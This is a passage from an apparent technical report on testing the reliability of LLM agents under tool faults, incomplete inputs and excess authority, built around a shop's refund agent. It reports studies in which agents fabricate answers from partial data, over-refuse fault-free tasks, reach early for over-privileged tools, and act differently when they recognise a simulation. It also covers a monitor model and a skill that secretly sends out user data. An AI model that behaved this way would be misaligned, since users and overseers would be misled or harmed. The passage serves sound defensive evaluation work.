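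On problems with known answers, Moss and colleagues used far fewer tests than random sampling and got more accurate estimates. But their problems had only one or two numerical dimensions. A customer's phrasing has no natural scale, so a surrogate would have much less information to use. The method is better suited to conditions such as conversation length or fault rate.

Finding failures can also require different tests from measuring how often they occur. *Evaluating More with Less* (2026) compares ways to choose a fifth of the tasks in a benchmark. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, choosing tasks by their estimated difficulty exposed a median of 53.0 failures, against 27.4 for random choice. But it gave poor estimates of the success rate on the full benchmark. The shop should therefore search for failures with one set of runs and measure its failure rate with another,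 drawn at random from ordinary cases.

### ReliabilityBench and AgentChaos

ReliabilityBench is a factorial experiment that varies the three dimensions in the definition of the failure boundary: repetition, rewording and fault intensity. Gupta tested Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, two models from 2024 that are now far behind the best, on 20 tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran as a ReAct agent, which alternates between reasoning and action, and as a Reflexion agent, which also reviews its own failures. Each combination of task, agent design, rewording level (three) and fault level (two) was run twice, for a total of 480 runs per model.

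Gemini succeeded in 155 of 160 runs (96.88%) with the original wording and 141 of 160 (88.12%) with the heaviest rewording, which added distracting details and corrections in the middle of the task. Half of the runs at each level also had tool faults, so the 96.88% isn't a fault-free baseline. The paper describes the 96.88% both as the success rate of single runs and as the rate at which two runs in a row succeed, but the counts fit only the single-run rate.

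Another 320 runs compared types of fault, with 80 runs for each. The agents succeeded 79 times when tools timed out and 75 times when a service rejected requests for arriving too quickly, which is known as rate limiting. Gupta concludes that rate limiting does the most damage. But the gap is only four runs, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about a fifth of the time.

Because ReliabilityBench has just two fault levels, it also can't show where between them performance starts to drop. Gupta advises companies to expect 70–80% success in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark. This goes beyond what the experiment measured, though it may be sensible caution.

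AgentChaos (Tan, Sun and colleagues, accepted at the ASE 2026 software engineering conference) injects faults into the replies that an agent's software receives from the model provider. It uses six faults: server errors, timeouts, empty replies, truncated replies, garbled text and the wrong format. Each can affect the model's text or its tool calls, and can occur once, on every call, on the first three calls, or on each call with a 30% probability. These options make 48 combinations, and 17 special cases bring the total to 65.

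The project's page, *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment*, reports results for five agent systems. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, MapCoder lost an average of 48.61 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. Each MapCoder agent passes its work to the next, so a damaged early reply can spoil everything after it. Three other multi-agent systems lost between 18 and 24 points. Truncated replies did more harm than server errors, which the systems could detect and retry. Automatic diagnosis identified truncation in only 4.3% of cases.

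In the page's figures, MapCoder did worst with all four models tested, but the order of the other three systems changed. EvoMAC lost the fewest points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the most of the three with GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Seed-1.8. These figures only partly support the page's claims that the ranking is identical for every model and that architecture determines robustness, "not model capability". *MAS-FIRE* (2026), which injected 15 types of fault into three multi-agent systems, reaches a more cautious conclusion that fits both sets of results: architecture matters as much as the model, and stronger models are not always more robust.

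### How many runs are enough?

If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row (0.9 to the eighth power). If it always fails the same 10% of tasks, it will succeed in all eight runs on the other 90%. The tester has to repeat each task to learn which figure is closer.

Testers usually express the uncertainty in a measured rate as a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that should capture the true rate in about 95% of experiments. In *Alpha* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, a conventional scripted planner succeeded in 48 of 75 runs (64%, with an interval from 52.7% to 73.9%). A language model in the same role succeeded in 33 of 75 (44%, with an interval from 33.4% to 55.3%).

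The difference could be mistaken for chance because the two intervals overlap slightly, but comparing the runs in pairs gives a clearer answer without more runs. Each run of the scripted planner had a matching run of the language model with the same random seed. In 60 pairs, the two planners had identical results. In the other 15, the tester had corrupted the planner's output, and the scripted planner succeeded every time while the language model never did. Pairing therefore also located the problem, which the two overall percentages could not do.

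A test with no failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 1%, so 1% is the 95% upper bound. After n runs without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n. The refund agent made no double payments in 100 runs with 10% of confirmations lost, which is compatible with a rate of up to 3%, three times what the shop tolerates. For an outcome that never occurred in 30 runs, He and colleagues give an interval of 0% to 11%.

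Even after 300 clean test runs, the shop could still see up to about 100 failures in 10,000 refunds. It might accept 100 extra payments of $60, which would cost $6,000, but it is unlikely to accept 100 emails that send a customer's details to a stranger. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs. The formula requires counting every run of the version under test, so a team that ignores early failures as "teething troubles" and starts counting afterwards can't use it.

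### When the calculation misleads

These formulas require the runs to be independent. Suppose the 300 clean runs consist of 30 tasks repeated ten times each. If success depends mainly on the task, the test resembles 30 observations more than 300, and the upper bound is closer to 10% than to 1%. ReliabilityBench has the same weakness, since each of its groups of 160 runs covers only 20 tasks. To allow for this, He and colleagues group runs that concern the same customer, order or reservation when they calculate intervals.

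Repeating the same tasks reduces uncertainty only up to a point. Seah and colleagues ran two models ten times on each task in two cybersecurity benchmarks. On one benchmark, 57% of the tasks had mixed results for one model and 49% for the other, so a single run would have been misleading. But the uncertainty in the success rate stopped shrinking after about five attempts per task. After that, a tester should use any extra runs on new tasks.

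The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. *AgentCheck* (2026) gave agents ten tests for each of 12 fault types. One agent, built on Google's Gemini, passed 96 of 120, or 80%. It passed all 40 tests in which tools failed outright and 37 of the 40 security tests, but only 19 of the 40 in which the data was poor. The overall 80% depends on the testers' choice to use equal numbers of each fault type. A company whose tools rarely fail but often return bad records should expect a pass rate much closer to half.

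*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) matches its mix of faults to incidents in 1,774 repositories of software for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to make it realistic. This is better than guessing, but people can report only the faults they notice, so silent faults are probably underrepresented. No mix is representative against an attacker, because someone who finds the one message in 10,000 that makes the agent overpay will send it repeatedly.

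### Lessons from a joint testing exercise

Seah and colleagues ran the tests above for an international network of government AI institutes, with participants from eight countries and the European Commission. They mainly wanted to learn how to test agents, rather than to rank models. Besides the cybersecurity tests, they gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages to see whether the agents would commit fraud or leak private information.

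A database query isn't always enough to determine whether an agent behaved safely, so two language models judged the runs, and people then labelled them too. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the human labels on 15–36% of tasks and the other on 23–41%. The judges tended to be more lenient than the people. In one case, they classified a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless.

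Automated judges do better with narrow questions. Kaynar and colleagues found that models agreed with each other much more closely when comparing an answer with known facts than when sorting behaviour into categories. In a study by He and colleagues, automated judges had to identify the step at which an agent first relied on false data, and the best were right only about half the time. A tester should therefore use a model only for what can't be determined from the target system's records, and check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

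The definition of success also caused trouble. In Farsi, the agents often began a harmful task but failed to finish it because they couldn't operate the translated tools. The Canadian team warned that such agents may become less safe as their Farsi improves. Similarly, an agent at the refund desk that never overpays because its payment calls keep failing may start overpaying once the calls work.

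The exercise used simulated tools, which prevented real harm but introduced errors. A simulated GitHub search didn't accept the real one's syntax, so agents that used the correct syntax got errors. Some agents also recognised the simulation. One of them invented an identity for a social security application and added that people should use "such simulations responsibly". An agent may comply in a test it believes is simulated but refuse with a real applicant, or the reverse.

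Kaynar and colleagues reduced this problem by using real files, databases and permission errors inside an isolated environment. The shop could do something similar with a copy of its order database and a payment service in test mode.

The test environment can also break by accident. In the cybersecurity tests, a keyword search found signs of environment problems in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one task gave the wrong name for a file the agent had to open, "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. The test caused these failures, so someone has to read the traces before blaming the agent.

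A real symptom of failure may not be its cause. One model had used up its text allowance in about 81% of its failed attempts on the harder benchmark, but doubling the allowance barely changed its success rate. The testers also took away the tool for running Python programs but left Python installed, and the models started it from the command line. To test an agent without Python, the testers would have had to uninstall it.

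## What do agents do when inputs are malformed or incomplete?

An agent may receive a record with a missing field, an amount written as text instead of a number, a list that stops halfway, or an error code from a service in place of data. The user's request may also leave out something the agent needs. (A later section covers data that is complete and well formed but false.) When its input is malformed or incomplete, the agent can finish the task another way, report that it can't, or give an answer that its data doesn't support. Kaynar and colleagues call an unsupported answer a fabrication, and they measured how often different faults lead to one.

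### Nine ways to break a tool

Their test environment, RetryRealistic, uses real files and databases and gives an agent eight tools for jobs such as reading files, running queries, making web requests and running shell commands. Each of the 30 tasks has a second route to the answer in case the usual one fails. The researchers combined every task with each fault type that suited it and ran each combination three times with each of four agents, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs.

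| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial result | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled result | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Program exits with an error | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
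| Database locked | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, did worst, with 18.9% of runs correct and 25.9% fabricated, compared with 67.6% and 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

Partial results were by far the most harmful fault. This fault drops rows from a result or, in a web response, rescales the numbers. In one run, a tool returned half the rows of a table, and the agent reported total revenue "across all rows" of $32,000 when the correct figure was $48,750. About a quarter of these faults left the data unchanged, so the fabrication rate on damaged data is probably higher than the measured 38%. Even DeepSeek fabricated in 27.2% of its runs with this fault.

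Kaynar and colleagues found that the type of fault explained 6.1% of the variance in fabrication and the model explained 3.8%. Their data support their conclusion that the fault matters more than the model, but most of the variance came from something else, perhaps differences between tasks.

When the operating system denied access, the agents usually reported it. They rarely found the other route, partly because the test stopped them from changing the file's permissions. When the researchers lifted this restriction, DeepSeek's rate of correct recovery on the affected tasks rose from 9.7% to 81.9%. This counts as a success in the test, but a shop might not want its agent to unlock a file that somebody locked on purpose.

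### Why partial data misleads

Missing data is harder for an agent to recognize than an explicit error such as "permission denied", because a table with half its rows missing looks just like a complete, shorter table. Kaynar and colleagues use the term "silent ingestion" for cases where the agent accepts damaged data the first time it sees it and bases an answer on it. In 554 of the 609 runs with a partial or garbled result, the agent repeated the call at most once, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication.

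Agents that retried a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7.0% of runs and failed honestly in 82.2%, while those that retried it once or never fabricated in 20.7%. This suggests that repeated failed attempts don't drive agents to invent answers, but the comparison is skewed. A partial result never visibly fails, so all the runs with partial results fall into the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate.

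Another experiment avoids this problem by interrupting the same call in the same tasks and changing only what came back. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received misleading partial data and in 16.0% when they received a denial. The rates were 25% and 0% for DeepSeek, and 37% and 33% for Llama-3.1-8B, so a clear denial hardly helped the weakest model.

Reasoning before each action gives an agent a chance to notice that a result looks incomplete. Removing this step raised fabrication on partial results from 38% to 52%. Telling agents never to invent a value reduced fabrication after explicit errors, but not after partial results (38% without the instruction, 40% with it). An agent that treats its data as complete has no reason to apply the instruction.

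Truncation isn't always dangerous, however. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked models for a single value, such as an account balance, from a tool that never returned a usable one. With a typical business prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash misled the user in 3.5% of cases when the response stopped before the value, and in 45.3% when the placeholder "[REDACTED]" replaced it. (Repeating the placeholder as if it were the value counted as misleading.) When the tool returned an explicit error, the rate was zero. In RetryRealistic, the model could still calculate a total from the remaining rows, whereas the truncated response here left no value to report. Truncation therefore seems most dangerous when the remaining data is enough to produce a plausible answer.

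*AgentCheck* found a similar contrast in the Gemini agent mentioned earlier and in other agents. It tested them with execution faults (timeouts, server errors, denied permissions and renamed fields) and data-quality faults (outdated, contradictory, irrelevant and unexpectedly empty results, all without an error code). GPT-4.1 mini passed 39 of 40 tests with execution faults and 15 of 40 with data-quality faults. The best agent, built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, passed 39 and 29. Empty results were especially hard for GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3, which each passed one test in ten. At the refund desk, an empty list of earlier refunds could mean that there were none or that the search failed.

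The two groups of faults also need different remedies. Automatic retries raised Llama's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10, but its score on outdated data went from 4 to 3. Retries also raised its score on denied permissions from 3 to 10, probably because the repeated call reached an undamaged tool, whereas a real denial would usually persist.

### A monitor for the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues also tested a monitor, a second model that watches the agent. It starts reviewing the agent's steps once an error has appeared and can intervene up to five times, for example to stop it from repeating a hopeless call. When the agent submits an answer, the monitor puts it through up to four checks:

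- **Grounding:** a program looks for the answer's main values in the tool results and objects if none of them appears there.
- **Restating:** if the answer contains no value to check, the program asks the agent to state its result.
- **Recomputing:** for a sum, average or count, the program repeats the calculation on the rows the agent retrieved. This runs before any grounding objection, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result.
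- **Relevance:** a language model checks whether the agent has answered a different question from the one it was asked.

The agent can revise its answer once after an objection, so a mistaken objection need not ruin a correct answer. In an earlier design, a language model only judged whether the answer was fabricated. It rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones (39 and 46 of 118 rejections, respectively).

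The full monitor raised correct recovery from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut fabrication from 17.3% to 10.8%. Without the relevance check, the figures were 54.7% and 13.4%. Some of the improvement may have come from the monitor's underlying model rather than its design, since it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model than any of the agents. With the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5's fabrication rate fell by 6.9 percentage points, but its correct recovery rate fell by 5.7 points.

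The monitor helped least with partial results, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In 224 of 324 such runs it never acted, because no error triggered it. The checks on the final answer couldn't compensate, since a total calculated from incomplete rows agrees with those rows.

### Half an order

Suppose a customer of the online shop bought a kettle ($60), a toaster ($45), a set of mugs ($25) and a tray ($20). The shop has already refunded the toaster and the mugs. The customer now returns the kettle and the tray and asks for the remaining $80. The order record has six rows, four for purchases and two for refunds, but the order service returns only the first three, with a status of "success". The agent adds up $60, $45 and $25 and refunds $130, which is $50 too much but within the agent's $200 limit.

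Whether a check catches the mistake depends on what it compares:

| Check | Catches it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Schema: each row has an item, a type and a numerical amount | No | The three rows that arrived are valid |
| Row count, compared with a count stored with the order | Yes | The stored count is six |
| Row count, taken from the response itself | No | The response contains three rows and reports three |
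| Checksum of the full record | Yes | Three rows produce a different checksum |
| Checksum calculated after the cut | No | It matches the shortened record |
| Recomputing the total from the rows received | No | The result is $130 again |
| Comparing the refund with the balance in the payment database | Yes | The balance is $80 |
| Repeating the call | Only if the fault is temporary | A bug that cuts long records will cut this one again |

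Checks can detect truncated data by comparing the rows received with something the truncation did not affect. One example is a checksum calculated before the truncation, which is a short code that changes with almost any change to the data. A schema, which specifies the required fields and their types, can also detect truncation if it requires a field at the end of the record, such as a closing balance, because the truncation would remove that field.

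No single check is enough. A stored row count misses a response in which one row is missing and another appears twice. A checksum catches this, but it can't reveal a manual refund that staff have not yet entered. The comparison with the payment database protects the shop's money most directly, because it tests the amount the agent is about to pay.

### What to do when a check fails

Shortened responses are common outside laboratories. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) reports that when 14 public research databases received requests for more records per page than they allow, six returned fewer records than requested, with a normal success code and no error.

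Where a service reports no total to compare with, the runtime can sometimes construct a test from extra queries. Let N(A) be the number of records that satisfy condition A. If every record either satisfies B or doesn't, then:

N(A and B) + N(A and not B) = N(A)

For example, the shop's counts of refunded and unrefunded orders from May should add up to its total orders for that month. If there were 400 orders and the service ignores the refund condition, both counts will be 400 and their sum will be 800. The test misses faults that keep the sum correct, and it can raise a false alarm if some records have no refund status.

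Dip and colleagues tested agents that had to count records in a catalogue whose replies were sometimes wrong. Without protection, seven open models gave wrong counts in 74.0% of the faulty runs. Warning the agents that the result had failed a check lowered this only to 70.1%, because they usually reported the number anyway. When the runtime withheld the number and accepted only counts that had passed the check, the error rate fell to 1.7%, with no loss of accuracy on tasks without faults.

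In most cases where the agent avoided an error, it said instead that it could not determine the count. Correct answers in the faulty runs also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. This is usually better for refunds, since overpayments are hard to recover. But the 1.7% covers only faults the test was designed to detect. On six other fault types, the runtime reduced wrong answers from 61.1% to 24.5%.

Sethi and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They told the model to write a line saying whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED" before it answered, and the share of misleading responses fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. However, every tool result in their test was unusable, so a model that always wrote "FAILED" would have got a perfect score. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how often the instruction would make a model reject good data.

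The runtime also has to check what the agent sends. *Schema First Tool APIs for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that explicit rules for requests, with clear messages about violations, should reduce errors and help agents correct them. If the refund agent writes "sixty" where the payment service expects a number, the runtime can reject the request and explain why. Newer models need this help less often. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) found that when a model chose the right action but wrote the request in the wrong form, it was usually from an earlier generation. Checking a request's form won't catch a wrong amount, such as a refund of $130 that should have been $80.

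Badly designed validation can even cause a failure. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a Qwen model that was forced to write its answer in a fixed format from the first word, which accidentally prevented it from calling tools. The model was supposed to check values against technical datasheets, but it never opened them and still produced well-formed answers that scored as correct. The problem was visible only in the record of tool calls. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026), a study of reported software bugs, found that the same model behaviour can produce a visible error or a plausible wrong result, depending on the runtime.

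### Defects elsewhere in the context

In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered four parts of an agent's context other than tool results: the user's request, the procedures to follow, information carried over from earlier in the conversation, and the tool descriptions. In each part, they removed something necessary, added something irrelevant or introduced an error, which gives 12 families of alterations. They applied these to 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks.

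All ten models tested did worse with the altered inputs. Scores fell by an average of 21.8% on APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and law, and by 26.4% on Toolathlon, which involves work across several software applications. On Toolathlon, removing information from the user's request did far more harm than any other alteration. On APEX-Agents, the differences between alterations were smaller, and errors in procedures did slightly more harm than the rest. A company therefore can't assume that the input defects most harmful to another company's agents will also be the most harmful to its own.

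In one APEX-Agents task, the agent must calculate how much value an acquisition adds. The correct method is to subtract the multiple the buyer paid (4.5) from the buyer's own valuation multiple (17.1) and multiply the difference by the target's annual earnings of $466 million, which gives $5,871.6 million. The researchers deleted the 17.1 from the notes carried over to the agent. The figure still appeared twice in a document the agent could open, but the agent neither looked for it nor asked the user. It multiplied 4.5 by 466 and reported $2,097 million, which is the purchase price.

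Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed an altered task after solving the original. In 27 of them, the agent never wrote that anything might be wrong, and in the other three it raised no doubts about its instructions, notes or tools. Each version ran only once, so some failures may be ordinary inconsistency. Still, the lack of expressed doubt matches the behaviour of agents given partial tool results.

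### When the request lacks information

Sometimes only the user has the missing information. If a customer writes "please refund my order" and has three orders, the agent has to ask which one. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses 263 pairs of tasks to test whether agents ask or decline when they should. Each pair contains a task that is ready to carry out and a nearly identical one with a defect, such as a missing detail or a broken tool, that should make the agent ask or decline. An agent passes a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

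Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 17 models, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks they should have carried out, but correctly held back in only 59.1% of the tasks they should not have. For pairs with a missing detail, scores ranged from 34.2% to 69.4%. The models were no more likely to refuse tasks that would change something, such as sending money, than tasks that only required a report.

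When an agent stops matters as well as whether it stops. Seven models cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. When a defect came to light only during the work, the agent had already received the relevant tool result in 74% of the cases where it failed to stop.

In *HIL-BENCH*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask the right questions. Each of its 300 programming and database tasks has three to five gaps, many of which an agent discovers only after starting work. For instance, a request to count "quick pit stops" doesn't define "quick". The agents could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the gaps.

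Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for what was missing. GPT-5.3-Codex's success rate fell from 86.0% to 5.3%. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask.

This collapse occurs partly because an agent must resolve every gap to pass the test. Claude found 61.2% of the gaps in the database tasks. If it found each gap independently at that rate, it would find all four in a typical task 14% of the time, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36% of the time. The 36% figure is close to its actual score, so Claude's low pass rate is compatible with asking about most of the gaps. GPT-5.3-Codex found only 14.0% of the gaps.

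### Needless questions and refusals

An agent that asks about everything also performs poorly. Trinh and colleagues therefore measure both recall (R), the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision (P), the share of its questions that concern a real gap. The combined score, 2PR/(P + R), is low if either is low. An agent that finds 80% of the gaps but asks 50 questions, only 8% of them relevant, scores 14.5%. Claude scored 57.5% on the database tasks, the best result in the study, although nearly half its questions were irrelevant.

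Forcing agents to ask more questions has mixed results. According to *Beyond Correctness* (2026), database agents often stop asking questions while information is still missing, and requiring a certain number of questions recovers much of the lost performance. But some of the extra questions are unimportant or ones the user can't answer. Training may work better. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for each relevant question and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones. Its questions and pass rate improved, and training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks.

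Caution can also stop useful work. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model in the study by Liu and colleagues that held back correctly more often (79.0%) than it acted correctly (76.5%). When Dip and colleagues told three GPT-5.6 models to check their own counts, wrong answers in faulty runs fell to 4.5%, but accuracy on tasks without faults dropped from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models refused to answer. When the runtime did the check instead, wrong answers fell to 0.5% and accuracy on tasks without faults was 98.1%.

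Most of the models in these studies are now well behind the best. RetryRealistic and *AgentCheck* used small or older models, so their failure rates probably overstate those of current agents. But newer models still have the same weaknesses. Without protection, the GPT-5.6 models gave wrong counts in 59.0% to 89.4% of faulty runs. In *AgentPerturb*, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% of its score on APEX-Agents and 12.6% on Toolathlon, and general ability was only weakly linked to robustness across the ten models.

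*PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for simulated users with different habits. On tasks that called for information, where users left out the most, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of cases. Across all models and tasks, 24% of the questions were about something the user had omitted, and 53% were about something the user had already said.

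## What goes wrong when an agent has more authority than its task needs?

The truncated order cost the shop $50. The same mistake could cost far more if the agent were able to refund any amount to any card, because an error can do only as much damage as the agent's authority allows. Security engineers therefore follow the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder stated in 1975. Under this principle, a program should run with only the privileges its job requires.

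An agent's job changes with every request. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that analyses a software project and sends a report to an outside address. Sending the report is fine if the user asked the assistant to send it, but excessive if the user only wanted a summary on their own computer.

### The confused deputy

In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described an accident on a commercial computing service. A compiler, which translates source code into a form a computer can run, had permission to write to a system directory so that it could save usage statistics. The directory also held the billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to write its debugging output, and one user chose the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records. Hardy called the compiler a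 confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on someone else's behalf.

A customer at the refund desk could ask the agent for the details of order 1190, which belongs to a neighbour. The customer isn't allowed to see that order, but the agent's credential gives it access to every order in the database. The order service receives a valid request from the agent and returns the record.

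The model may lack the information it needs to refuse. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined four runtimes from the OpenClaw family, open-source systems that connect agents to chat channels and tools. None gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what that user was allowed to do.

One study tested ten models on 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. Both scenarios in a pair contain the same request, but the model should carry it out in one and refuse in the other because the user's permissions or the author of a document differ. When the models weren't told the permissions or the verified authors, they carried out the request in both scenarios in 55% of pairs and handled both correctly in only 5.8%. When the runtime supplied this information, they handled both correctly in 49% of pairs.

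Most of the remaining failures were legitimate requests that the models didn't carry out, often because they treated the data as sensitive. Blocking every unauthorised call would have raised the score to only 63%, because blocking calls can't add an action that the model never requests.

### Four sources of excess

The simplest source of excess authority is too many tools. According to *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025), GitHub's official MCP server offers more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files, and most programs that connect to such servers have no easy way to select a safe subset. Almost all of these programs also enable new tools automatically when a server adds them, so an agent's authority can grow without any decision by the people who run it.

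A single tool can also have more authority than its task needs. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes email summarisers that can delete or send messages, and file tools that can change a user's whole home directory when they need only one project folder. The shop's refund tool has this problem if it accepts any amount and any card. The shop can't remove the tool, because the agent needs it for every legitimate refund.

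Credentials may allow too much or last too long. Many services use OAuth, a standard that lets a program act on a user's account without the user's password. An OAuth permission usually covers a kind of action, such as making payments, without specifying the details. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that a spending cap can also be too broad, since an agent with a $500 cap isn't entitled to pay $499 when the user told it to pay $100. A fixed key keeps working until somebody cancels it. *MCP-38* adds that servers tend to request more permissions when they add features and keep those permissions after the features are removed.

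Finally, an agent may find credentials in its environment. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them still valid. Any program that can read such a file can use the secrets in it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) quotes the documentation for local MCP servers, which warns that a server runs with the permissions of the user's account. Nobody grants this authority on purpose, so it doesn't appear on a list of the agent's tools.

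### Measuring the excess

To measure the agent's excess authority, the shop has to list what the agent can do and what the shop has authorised, then subtract the second list from the first. Suppose the shop has also given the agent a tool for running scripts, on a server where a developer once saved the main payment key:

| Route | What the agent can do | What the shop has authorised | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
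| Order tool | Read any order | Read this customer's orders | Everyone else's orders |
| Refund tool | Refund any amount to any card | Refund what is owed, up to $200, to the original card | Larger, repeated or redirected refunds |
| Email tool | Write to any address | Write to this customer | All other addresses |
| Payment key on the server | Make any payment from the account | Nothing | Everything |

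The first list should come from tests and credential settings rather than from descriptions. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) studied skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that extend an agent. Among skills that declared any permissions, more understated what they could do than overstated it. Phone apps have the opposite problem because a phone blocks an app from using a permission it hasn't requested, while a skill's declaration doesn't restrict what the skill can do.

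An auditor can also compare an agent's permissions with what its task needs, which is often less than the operator has authorised. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) did this for serverless applications, small cloud programs that run on demand. Developers had granted them 538,390 permissions, but they needed only 1,896. Wildcards, which grant a whole family of permissions in one entry, make such totals very large.

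However, a task doesn't always have a single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found tasks for which two permissions are each sufficient and neither includes the other. The refund agent might learn about an earlier refund from the order records, which contain addresses, or from the payment records, which contain card details, so somebody has to decide which exposure is worse.

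Counting permissions also treats a harmless one like a dangerous one. Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ajar*, therefore give each unneeded call a weight of 1, 3, 9 or 27, depending on whether anyone can undo it and whether it affects other people or money. They define the leakage of a defence, meaning any layer that approves or blocks tool calls, as:

leakage = weight of the unneeded calls it allows / weight of all the unneeded calls tested

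Suppose a tester offers nine unneeded reads, each with a weight of 1, and one unneeded transfer with a weight of 27. A defence that blocks the reads and allows the transfer stops nine of the ten calls, but its leakage is 27/36, or 75%.

### What a limit is worth

If the payment service rejects any refund above $200 and any refund after the fiftieth in a day, the agent can lose at most $200 × 50 = $10,000 a day. This holds whether the cause is a bug, a misunderstanding or a fraudster, so the shop doesn't need to predict how the agent might fail. With the uncapped payment key, the agent could lose everything in the account.

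The total loss also depends on how long the problem lasts. If it starts on Friday morning and nobody looks at the refunds until Monday, the maximum loss is $30,000 over the three days. A credential that expires after a day reduces this to $10,000, if the agent can't renew it without a person's help.

The bound fails if the limits are in the wrong place. If five copies of the agent each keep their own count, the shop could lose $50,000 a day. If the limits appear only in the agent's instructions, there is no bound. Even a well-enforced cap permits 50 wrong refunds a day, and on a busy day it delays valid refunds after the fiftieth. The cap also doesn't cover the order and email tools, so the agent could disclose any number of private details unless the shop sets a separate limit.

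### How common is over-privilege?

Wu and colleagues examined 68,312 skills from public marketplaces. Their software generated tasks for each skill, ran them, and checked whether the skill did anything that the request didn't authorise or the task didn't need. It confirmed such actions in 6,590 skills, or 9.6%. One skill, called "deep-work", was supposed to record a user's working sessions and draw a chart, but it also told the agent to collect the computer's network settings and command history and send them out. The software was right in 94% of the cases it flagged when compared with human labels on 200 skills, so the count is probably sound, though it includes unnecessary actions that harm nobody.

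The figures for tool servers are less direct. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found 7,973 live servers, of which 40.55% required no login, 29% used fixed tokens or keys and 30.45% used OAuth. A server without a login might still offer only public data. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, scanned 2,562 servers and found code for network access in 1,438 and for system operations, such as starting other programs, in 1,237. These counts measure what the servers can do, which may be no more than their tasks need. A web-search tool, for example, needs network access. None of these studies compares what deployed agents can do with what their operators have authorised.

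Agents often use more authority than they need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, wrote 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task, but each ordinary tool failed temporarily on its first call. Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool too early in more than 30% of scenarios. GPT-5.2 did so in under 10%, mostly after ordinary tools had failed: 5 times before trying any, 13 times after trying one and 35 times after trying two. Similarly, an agent that can make bank transfers might use one when a refund service is slow.

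Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, added a privilege note to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10". This reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while a note about response times had no such effect. On most models, though, the privilege note mainly delayed the switch to powerful tools until every ordinary tool had failed once. Combining the note with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

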